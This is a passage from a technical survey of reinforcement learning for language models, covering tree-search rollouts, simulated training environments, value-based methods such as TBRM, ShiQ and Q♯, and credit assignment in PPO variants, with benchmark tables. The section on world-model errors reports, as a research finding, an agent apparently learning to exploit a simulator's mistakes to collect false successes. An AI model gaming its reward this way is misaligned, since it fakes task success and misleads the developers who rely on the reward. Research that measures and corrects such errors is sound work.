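|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.3 | 40.4 | 57.0 |
| DAPO | 34.1 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
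| TreeRL | 35.1 | 42.7 | 58.6 |
| TreePO | 35.7 | 43.5 | 59.2 |
| Tree-GRPO | 36.5 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| PROS | 37.7 | 45.5 | 60.8 |
| GraphPO | 40.9 | 48.9 | 64.0 |

In GraphPO's experiments, the four tree methods beat DAPO by 0.5 to 3.6 points. This is useful outside evidence because favoring older tree methods over DAPO would not obviously have helped the paper. GraphPO's own lead needs independent confirmation, since that result favors the method the paper introduces.

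Two branches of a search tree may reach the same intermediate result, and tree search then wastes computation by exploring both separately. GraphPO has the model summarize each partial solution and treats branches as equivalent if their summaries are similar enough. Equivalent branches share evidence about which next steps succeed, and GraphPO uses less computation to explore them again.

Tree search may also narrow the policy over time, even if it makes each batch of answers more varied. TreeRL's trees contained about twice as many different answers as independent sampling produced, but in GraphPO's experiments entropy fell fastest under tree methods. The suggested reason is that branches from the same opening compete directly, so training quickly strengthens the winning branches.

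The branching point can also follow the structure of the task. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) has a model propose several ideas for an algorithm and write several programs for each, so that an idea isn't rejected because of one badly written program. For search agents, *R²-Searcher* (2026) calculates that branching yields about 1.5 times as many complete rollouts for the same budget. Accuracy has improved only slightly so far. On four sets of web-research tasks in the GraphPO study, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 9.4% with GRPO, 10.3% with Tree-GRPO and 11.8% with GraphPO.

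### Why AlphaZero's method stays mostly outside the loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used search much more heavily. Before each move, it ran Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly follows promising moves, estimates the resulting positions with a value network and passes the estimates back up the tree. The policy then learned to prefer the moves the search had visited most. The search chose better moves than the policy alone, so imitating it improved the policy, which made the next search stronger.

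MCTS fits language models less well because each step of the search depends on the results of earlier ones, while inference software is fastest when it generates many texts at once. Hou and colleagues found that MCTS solved fewer problems than independent sampling with the same amount of compute. TreeRL's search is much simpler than AlphaZero's because it needs only about two rounds of generation and finishes every answer instead of using a value network to score unfinished ones.

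Search is more common at inference and in data generation than inside the reinforcement-learning loop. At inference, a user may accept a slow search to solve one hard problem. In data generation, a developer can run the search once, keep the good solutions and train on them repeatedly. Search can supply labels for process reward models in the same way. Inside the reinforcement-learning loop, the policy keeps changing, so training has to wait for a new search after each update. The usual policy gradient also assumes that answers are ordinary samples from the policy, and answers selected by search are not. These problems explain why search is less common in the loop, but they don't rule out that it could be worthwhile there.

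### Practicing in a simulated environment

Tree search is harder to use when an agent changes files or websites that the developer can't easily reset, and real websites can also be slow. A text world model avoids both problems by using a language model to predict the environment's response from the history and the agent's latest action.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, introduce a system of this kind called DreamGym. It works as follows:

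1. The developers collect recorded rollouts from the real environment, such as those published for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. A language model adds an explanation of why each action led to the next state.
2. They fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model to write the explanation and then the next state. A shopping page becomes a short list of products and buttons instead of raw HTML.
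3. The agent attempts a task. After each action, the simulator reads the task, the history and a few similar past examples, reasons about the effect and writes the next state. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.
4. Ordinary GRPO or PPO updates the agent, and the new rollouts join the store of examples.
5. The system picks tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and generates harder versions of them.

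The agent can then train briefly in the real environment. Chen and colleagues tested three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated online shop, ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a virtual home, and WebArena-Lite. These are the average success rates with GRPO:

| Training | Real interactions during RL | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
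| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Training in DreamGym followed by brief training in the real environment beat training only in the real environment on all three benchmarks, with 5,000 real interactions instead of 80,000. The 5,000 excludes the recorded rollouts used to train the simulator, but even if those added 20,000 interactions, the total would be less than a third of 80,000. On WebArena-Lite, training in DreamGym also took between a fifth and a third of the time and computation that training in the real environment took.

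On WebArena-Lite, agents trained only in DreamGym had success rates of 9% to 15%, according to Chen and colleagues' results table, although their text reports rates above 30%. The benchmark has 165 tasks, so the average gain is only about nine tasks.

The methods also differ in more than the simulator, because the agents trained in the real environments had no generated tasks. When Chen and colleagues removed task generation from DreamGym, success fell to 57.3% on WebShop and 7.3% on WebArena-Lite, no better than training in the real environments. Some of DreamGym's advantage may therefore come from its curriculum of generated tasks. Removing the simulator's written reasoning lowered success by a similar amount, to 55.8% and 7.3%.

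Other simulators have also matched or beaten real environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes Simia-RL, in which one language model simulates the environment and calculates the reward. Agents trained this way did better on OfficeBench than agents trained in the real environment. The survey suggests that simulated replies may be more consistent and easier to explore. It also warns of hallucination drift, in which an agent reaches situations absent from the simulator's training data and its replies stop resembling those of any real environment.

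### How errors mislead the policy

Even a fairly accurate simulator can give misleading rewards when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its rollouts, and the simulator counts all of these as successes, along with 5% of the failures. It rewards 10% + 4.5% = 14.5% of the rollouts, and 31% of the rewarded rollouts are failures. Training therefore also reinforces the behavior that led to those failures.

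Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, measured this effect in WebShop. They trained an agent with a public 7-billion-parameter world model, then replayed its recorded actions in the actual WebShop program. After 30 updates, 37 of 1,024 rollouts were false successes, meaning purchases that succeeded only in the world model. After 75 updates, there were 131, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. This suggests that the agent was learning to exploit the world model's mistakes.

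One wrong reward can distort the advantage of every rollout in a group, because GRPO compares rollouts with one another. Suppose four simulated rollouts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, but the second rollout actually failed. The simulated advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, while the correct ones are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If every rollout receives the same wrong reward, the simulated and correct advantages are both zero. Mao and colleagues found that 422 of 434 groups with at least one error had distorted advantages.

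They also tried mixing simulated and real practice, with these results on 200 test tasks:

| Source of practice | Groups of rollouts in the real program | Success after 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Real program only | 2,400 | 63.5% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 56.5% |
| A random half in the real program | 1,200 | 61.0% |
| 30 real updates, then a mixture | 1,440 | 64.5% to 68.5% |

Training first in the real program and then on a mix of real and simulated practice gave the best results. But training only in the real program had already reached 66.0% after 90 updates, when it had also used 1,440 real groups. The best mixture beat this by only 2.5 points, or five tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that real practice corrects a simulator than that a simulator improves on real practice.

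A developer who can run only a few real checks has to decide which rollouts to replay. Mao and colleagues use a lightweight text classifier to estimate how likely each attempt is to succeed in reality, then check the groups whose advantages would probably change most. With a quarter of the groups checked, an agent that had already trained for 75 updates in the simulator reached 62.0% on 500 development tasks, compared with 55.0% for random checks. For agents trained from scratch, the average gain over three runs was only 3 points. The important errors also vary by environment. In replayed ALFWorld rollouts, false failures outnumbered false successes.

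Simulation could save even more when a single reward requires running an experiment. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) trains AI-research agents to maximize the score a language model predicts for their solutions. Predicted scores may differ from real ones, so the method, called WMRL, corrects the predictions using some real runs.

Such a correction can fail even if it ranks the solutions correctly. Mao and colleagues give the example of three rewards, 0, 0.8 and 1, where the middle one is above the mean of 0.6. If the correction changes it to 0.2, the order stays the same, but the middle reward is now below the new mean of 0.4, so training discourages the middle solution instead of encouraging it.

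### Is a pretrained model already a world model?

In their one paragraph on model-based learning, Yang and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model is already an implicit model of how language unfolds, so reinforcement learning on top of it could count as model-based. The paragraph mentions none of the simulators discussed above, although DreamGym had appeared in November 2025.

For plain text, calling GRPO model-based is mostly a change of label. The transition rule doesn't have to be learned, so pretraining supplies a policy, and GRPO uses it as one. The label doesn't reduce the number of rollouts or let the model look ahead.

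The argument for learned models is stronger for agents. Pretraining text includes web pages, command-line sessions and conversations, so a language model has learned something about what usually follows a command or a question. If its predictions were reliable, an agent could practice against a copy of itself that simulates the environment, without first collecting real rollouts. It could also compare the likely effects of several actions, including irreversible ones, before taking one. Developers might also have reason to keep training the model to predict tool outputs during reinforcement learning, since the usual practice of masking those outputs from the loss does nothing to preserve this knowledge.

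Some methods already depend on this implicit knowledge. WMRL's simulator starts from the same language model as its agent. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses an unmodified language model to predict experimental results, but gives it records of real experiments to read. DreamGym's simulator needs fine-tuning, though a few thousand recorded interactions are enough for useful results.

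The predictions are still unreliable. Mao and colleagues tested a simulator made specifically for WebShop, but it mislabeled 4% to 14% of rollouts. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests prediction more directly by giving a model the current state and the code behind an action, then checking the predicted result. But this measures whether a model can apply rules it has been given, not whether it can predict how an unfamiliar website works without them.

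*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of Diplomacy, a board game in which an agent faces six other players. Errors accumulated over long rollouts, and the models misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken in the recorded games. Plans also looked more successful in simulation than they were in the real game. Fine-tuned models made far fewer mistakes about untried actions when given the other players' moves, and using a model to choose actions helped mainly in that case. An implicit world model may therefore be more useful for predicting a program that follows fixed rules than for predicting a customer who can respond in many reasonable ways.

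## Learning values instead of a policy

PPO and GRPO change token probabilities directly. A value-based method instead learns the action values $Q(s,a)$ and chooses actions by them. The best-known example is Q-learning, which DeepMind's Deep Q-Network used to play Atari video games. After each step, Q-learning adjusts one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

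Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update moves the old estimate toward the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. Suppose the old estimate is 0.2, the best next action has a value of 0.8, and this step brings no reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discount, the new estimate is 0.26.

The Q-learning update needs only a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The action can come from any policy, so Q-learning can use old rollouts, or those of another model, without importance ratios. This is its main attraction for language models, because generating rollouts takes a lot of compute.

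### Why Q-learning fits a language model badly

A language model outputs probabilities, not returns. It may give "the" a probability of 0.9 because the word is common, even if the sentence leads to a wrong answer. The logits aren't values either. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining doesn't determine the logits' overall level. Earlier methods therefore often added a new output layer with random weights and trained it to predict returns. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) argues that this wastes much of what the model learned in pretraining. It also cites evaluations in which Q-learning often did worse than supervised fine-tuning on language tasks.

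The maximum value over a whole vocabulary is hard to estimate. Suppose every next token has a true value of zero, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100,000 tokens, the highest estimate will be about 0.44, and the update carries this error into the previous token's estimate. Most tokens never appear in a given state in the training data, so nothing corrects their estimates.

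Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShiQ* that one-step updates also carry a final reward back only one token at a time, so it takes about 1,000 updates to reach the start of a 1,000-token answer. Deep Q-learning usually keeps a second, older copy of the network to compute its targets, which takes a lot of memory when the network is a large language model.

### How a reference penalty links probabilities to values

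A penalty for leaving a reference model offers a way around the mismatch between probabilities and values. In a single state, suppose the policy should maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The first term is the expected value, and the second is the KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

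Solving this definition for $Q$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore proportional to the reference probability times $e^{Q/\beta}$.

Suppose two tokens have reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0 and 1, and let $\beta = 0.5$. The weights are $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$ and $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.739$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The penalty limits how much the better token's probability increases. With $\beta = 0.1$ that probability would be above 0.999, and with $\beta = 2$ only about 0.15.

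Solving for the value gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$$

In the example, $V = 0.25$, and the left side is −0.25 for the first token and 0.75 for the second. These differ by 1, as do the two tokens' values. Comparing a trained model's log-probabilities with those of its reference therefore already shows how much better one token is than another.

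This also works for whole answers. $Q$ and $V$ now include the penalties on later tokens. When the only reward comes at the end, the value of writing a token equals the value of the state it leads to, so the intermediate terms cancel along the answer. For a prompt $x$, every possible answer $y$ with reward $R(x,y)$ satisfies

$$V(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y)$$

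In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that token-level reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one in text generation.

### The same identity in DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It follows from the equation for whole answers. $V(x)$ is the obstacle, because computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. But $V(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model:

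$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO trains the model to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible under this formula. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives the preferred answer a 62% chance of being chosen.

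Changes of −5 and −10 would also give 62%, so DPO can reduce its loss while making both answers less likely. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this on a path-finding task, where accuracy fell to zero. DPO also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which only an infinite gap in reward would explain a preference that never varies. Clavier and colleagues tested DPO with three possible actions, where the better action won every comparison, and it converged to the wrong policy, as the formula predicts.

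### Training the model on a value equation

Some methods train the language model itself to represent values. *Q-SFT*, from November 2024, is now mainly of historical interest because its text experiments used GPT-2 models. It computes a target value between 0 and 1 for each recorded token, much as Q-learning does. The model is trained to give that token more probability when the target is higher and to spread the rest over the other tokens. In the simplest case, the learned probability is about the token's value times how often it appears in the data. If players in the data chose a word 40% of the time and its value is 0.5, the model learns a probability of about 0.2.

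Hong and colleagues used *Q-SFT* to train a 345-million-parameter model on recorded games. In Twenty Questions, where the player loses a point for each question that isn't a correct guess, the model averaged −13.1, compared with −17.3 for supervised fine-tuning and −14.2 for ILQL, an older Q-learning method. On Wordle, *Q-SFT* scored −2.11 and ILQL −2.08, both well above supervised fine-tuning at −3.81. The final policy combines the value model with a second model trained to imitate the data, so it needs both models at inference.

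Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use the equation for whole answers directly. Their method, TBRM, minimizes the squared amount by which the current model violates it:

$$\left(V_\theta(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - R(x,y)\right)^2$$

The prompt's value, $V_\theta(x)$, comes from the overall level of the logits at the first token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the model can use this level to store the value without a separate critic.

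They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens and the same number of steps for every method. These are average scores over six tests:

| Method | Answers per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
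| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

With one answer per prompt, TBRM came within about a point of GRPO and took about a third as long per step on the larger model. This is the best evidence here that a value-based method can learn more from each rollout. But GRPO used groups of four answers per prompt, which give it a noisy baseline, so TBRM's advantage might shrink with larger groups.

TBRM is also closer to a policy gradient than its name suggests. The derivative of the squared error pushes the log-probability of every token in the answer by the same amount, in proportion to

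$$R(x,y) - V_\theta(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can approach the best policy using data from any source, if the data cover the relevant states well enough. However, in their experiments they sampled fresh answers from the current model at every step, so they didn't test whether TBRM can reuse old answers.

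A small follow-up suggests that the learned baseline can be unstable. Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle and found that the loss of plain TBRM oscillated without a clear downward trend. Subtracting the average error of the other answers to the same prompt steadied the loss. But the subtraction also cancels $V_\theta(x)$, so most of the loss again depends on a group baseline, and the method needs more than one answer per prompt. After 100 steps, the modified method reached 78% pass@16 and 56% pass@1, compared with 74% and 55% for plain TBRM. After 150 steps, its pass@16 had risen to 84%, but its pass@1 had fallen to 46%.

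ShiQ, short for "shifted Q", applies a similar equation from every position in the answer, not just from the prompt. It therefore needs a value for each partial answer and can use rewards that arrive partway through. Clavier and colleagues made three changes to ordinary Q-learning:

1. They include the reference model's log-probabilities in the trained logits. The finished model can then generate text in the usual way, without loading the reference model.
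2. They subtract the reference model's own logits and state values from the equation. Otherwise, training would change the logits even if every reward were zero, just to make their overall levels consistent. The correction is a form of potential-based shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.
3. They add up rewards and penalties from each position to the end of the answer. A final reward then reaches every token in one update.

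In a small grid world with one reward along the way and another at the end, only ShiQ consistently collected both. DPO and CoPG, a method that learns from the scores of paired answers, missed the intermediate reward. Clavier and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on fixed datasets. On single replies, ShiQ roughly matched CoPG without needing paired answers. On function calling over several turns, where it could use the reward from each turn, ShiQ beat both CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO. Clavier and colleagues didn't compare ShiQ with PPO or GRPO, or train it on answers generated during training.

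### Steering a frozen model

Other methods, known as value-guided decoding, leave the language model's weights unchanged and train a separate network to adjust its token probabilities during generation. According to Yang and colleagues, ILQL learns cautious value estimates from recorded data and uses them to shift the logits toward tokens with higher expected rewards. Transfer Q* derives its estimates from another model that has already been aligned, so it doesn't need to train a value network.

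Q♯, pronounced "Q-sharp", rests on a convenient property of text generation. Appending a token has a certain result, so the optimal values depend only on the rewards that the frozen model would get by continuing on its own. If the frozen model succeeds with probability $p(s,a)$ after writing token $a$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\left[1 - p(s,a) + p(s,a)\,e^{1/\beta}\right]$$

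The value network therefore only has to predict whether an answer will succeed, which is ordinary supervised learning. The steered model writes the beginning of an answer, the frozen model finishes it, and a verifier labels the result a success or failure. The target doesn't move during training because the model that finishes the answers is frozen, and no value estimate depends on another.

Suppose the frozen model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and succeeds 10% of the time after it, and gives another token a probability of 0.1 and succeeds 60% of the time after it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the steered probabilities are about 60% and 40%. These almost exactly match each token's share of the frozen model's correct answers, since $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. Q♯ therefore raises the probability of solutions the frozen model can already produce, but it can't produce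 a solution that has zero probability under that model.

An earlier method, CD, plugs the frozen model's ordinary expected reward into the exponential formula, which can favor the wrong branch. For example, one branch might always give a reward of 0.1, while another gives 1 in 5% of the frozen model's attempts and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05. When the penalty is small, CD therefore favors the first branch, while Q♯ favors the second because steering can also guide later choices toward the reward of 1.

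Zhou and colleagues used a value network with 1 billion parameters to steer several Llama models. These are the percentages of problems solved with a single answer:

| Frozen model | Test | No steering | CD | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH-500 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
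| Llama 3 70B | MATH-500 | 45.6 | not reported | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH-500 | 60.6 | not reported | 63.1 |

A value network with 3 billion parameters raised the last two scores to 46.7% and 64.1%. Several of the gains on MATH-500 amount to only a few questions, and they are far below what the theory allows. With perfect estimates and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would solve it more than 99% of the time after steering. The main limit is probably how well a small network can predict success from an unfinished answer.

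The comparison with policy gradients is more striking, but comes from an artificial task. The model gets a graph in which several paths of equal length leave a central point, and it has to write the path to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches it to pick the first step at random, so with five paths it succeeds 20% of the time. REINFORCE never beat this rate, while Q♯ and CD solved nearly every test graph. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this shortcut is hard for a model to unlearn, whereas a separate value network doesn't have to unlearn it. They didn't compare Q♯ with PPO or GRPO on mathematics.

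Steering requires more computation each time the model is used, because the value network has to evaluate possible tokens throughout each answer. But the developer never has to backpropagate through the large model, and can change the strength of the steering without retraining.

### Promised and measured efficiency

Yang and colleagues credit value-based methods with better sample efficiency, more stable training and stronger convergence guarantees. The convergence guarantees are proven, but the evidence for sample efficiency is limited. TBRM got similar results from a quarter as many answers, but it used fresh data. ShiQ learned from fixed data, but wasn't compared with GRPO. The main reason to want a value-based method is to match GRPO with less total compute by reusing old rollouts, and none of these experiments shows that.

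Methods that learn values differ in the extra components they need. TBRM needs a reference model, which several recent recipes have dropped, but it adds no other network to the usual GRPO setup. The KL penalty weight $\beta$ also needs careful tuning. In Li's experiments, a high $\beta$ stalled training and a very low one made the policy collapse.

The largest model in these tests is the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose weights stayed frozen. TBRM and ShiQ, which change the model's weights, were tested only up to 7 billion parameters. TBRM's 2,048-token limit is much shorter than the answers of current reasoning models. The experiments were all single-turn except for ShiQ's function-calling test and *Q-SFT*'s games and shopping tasks. They therefore provide little evidence about the long agentic tasks where saving rollouts would help most.

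### Letting the critic train the policy

In PPO, the critic supplies only a baseline. In soft actor-critic (SAC), the policy learns directly from the critic's values. With a reference penalty in place of SAC's usual entropy bonus, a language-model version would maximize this at each state:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\left[Q_\phi(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

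Here $Q_\phi$ is the critic's estimate. Suppose the model is computing 17 × 24 and writes "64" instead of the correct "68". PPO can make "64" less likely, but that rollout provides no signal favoring "68" over any other token. A SAC-style update could raise the probability of "68" even though the model didn't write it, as long as the critic already assigns it a high value.

Yang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that this kind of training was absent. One of the obstacles they name, the computation needed to backpropagate through the critic, depends on the design. A robot's action is a vector of continuous numbers, so the gradient has to pass through the critic to reach it. With a finite vocabulary, the update can treat the critic's outputs as fixed weights in the sum above, without passing a gradient through the critic. But the critic then needs a reasonable value for every token, including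 untried ones, and the policy will move toward any token whose value is too high.

Whether SAC is absent also depends on how it is defined. Yuan and colleagues use "soft actor-critic style" for DQO and OREO, two methods from 2024 that train a policy and a separate value network to satisfy an equation much like ShiQ's. In their account, the value network helps make the two sides of the equation equal, and the policy isn't trained to maximize a critic's score.

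A critic that covers a whole vocabulary is feasible. Zhou and colleagues built a version of their 1-billion-parameter network that estimates the value of every token in Llama's vocabulary at once. On validation problems, steering with it was only about one point less accurate than steering with the version that evaluates one candidate token at a time. But their method, Q♯, always estimates the success of the same frozen model. A SAC-style critic would have to stay accurate while the policy changed, and nobody has shown that a small network can do this for a large language model.

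## Credit assignment: full returns or bootstrapped estimates

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a result. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution, drops a minus sign in a 30-token step about halfway through, and gets the wrong answer. If half the solutions in its group are correct, GRPO gives every token of this solution an advantage of −1. The faulty step therefore receives only 0.3% of the blame, in proportion to its length.

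GRPO needs many rollouts to average out the blame on sound steps, and an algorithm that could locate the error might need fewer.

### From one step to the full return

A critic can help by estimating the chance of success before and after each action. The difference is called the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A one-step TD method uses $\delta_t$ itself as the advantage. This is bootstrapping, because $V(s_{t+1})$ stands in for everything that hasn't happened yet. A Monte Carlo method waits for the actual return and uses $G_t - V(s_t)$. Between these extremes, an algorithm can count $k$ actual rewards before it turns to the critic:

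$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses, takes a weighted average of all these estimates. With $D$ actions left in the rollout, the $k$-step estimate has a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ for every $k$ below $D$, and the full return has the remaining weight, $\lambda^{D-1}$. The average simplifies to a sum of TD errors:

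$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{D-1}\,\delta_{t+D-1}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the one-step estimate remains, and at 1 only the full return.

Take a four-step solution whose second step is wrong, with a final reward of 0 and no discount. The critic's values here are invented:

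| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.10 | −0.19 | −0.60 |
| 2 (the error) | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 3 (sound) | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 4 (sound) | 0.1 | 0 (finished) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

For the second step at $\lambda = 0.5$, the sum is −0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.575. Under the one-step estimate, the error gets most of the blame and the first step gets a little credit. Under the full return, the first step gets almost as much blame as the error.

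The one-step estimate depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic misses the error and still gives a value of 0.7 after the second step, that step's one-step advantage becomes 0, and the third step gets −0.6 for a mistake made in the second. More rollouts won't correct this unless the critic improves. With $\lambda = 1$, the second step still gets −0.7, and errors in the subtracted baseline average out. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore reduces noise but risks more bias.

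### Why bootstrapping failed on long reasoning

PPO's usual setting, $\lambda = 0.95$, comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and make the return noisy. In the GAE sum, the final reward is part of the last TD error, whose weight shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token further back, even with no discount. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, points out that 100 tokens before the end, the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. At the start of a 10,000-token answer, it is about $10^{-223}$.

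The decay would be harmless if the critic were accurate, because its values would drop where the error occurs. But PPO usually trained the critic on targets built with the same $\lambda$. So early in a long answer, the critic learned almost entirely from its own estimates a few dozen tokens later, which were no better grounded in real results.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, identified a second problem. Developers commonly started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers and rated unfinished ones low. The critic's values therefore rose as the text got longer, and each rise counted as a positive TD error. This inflated the advantage estimates most for the earliest tokens, so training favored those tokens and the answers became shorter. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained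 this way lost its long reasoning and scored 5.6% on AIME.

### Separate settings for the policy and the critic

Their method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), addresses both problems. Before training the policy, it trains the critic on the actual results of answers sampled from the frozen policy. The critic then learns from full returns ($\lambda = 1$), while the policy keeps a lower $\lambda$. The reasoning is that a critic fitted by squared error can tolerate noisy targets, but noise in the policy gradient slows learning.

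These are the AIME scores with answers of up to 8,000 tokens:

| Method | Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | – | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

The last row uses a critic without bootstrapping. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 added 12.5 points. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that bootstrapping itself can help with long reasoning.

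The comparison with GRPO is less clear. With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%, but the two scored about the same on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME after training the same base model with GRPO on different data, so this GRPO baseline may have been weak.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that using a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias. Their derivation shows this for the subtracted baseline, but when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, critic values also enter the bootstrapped returns, where errors can still bias the gradient. VC-PPO reduces these errors by training a better critic.

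*VAPO* builds on this method and ties the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the answer, $n$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The GAE weights then add up to about $\alpha n$, so the estimate looks ahead over roughly 5% of the answer. This gives a $\lambda$ of 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. These are the scores on AIME 2024, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

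| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ settings | 33% |
| VAPO without the length-based $\lambda$ | 45% |
| DAPO | 50% |
| VAPO | 60% |

VAPO peaked at 60% or 61% in each of three repeated runs. Its ten-point lead over DAPO comes partly from credit assignment and partly from training the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that training, VAPO scored 54%.

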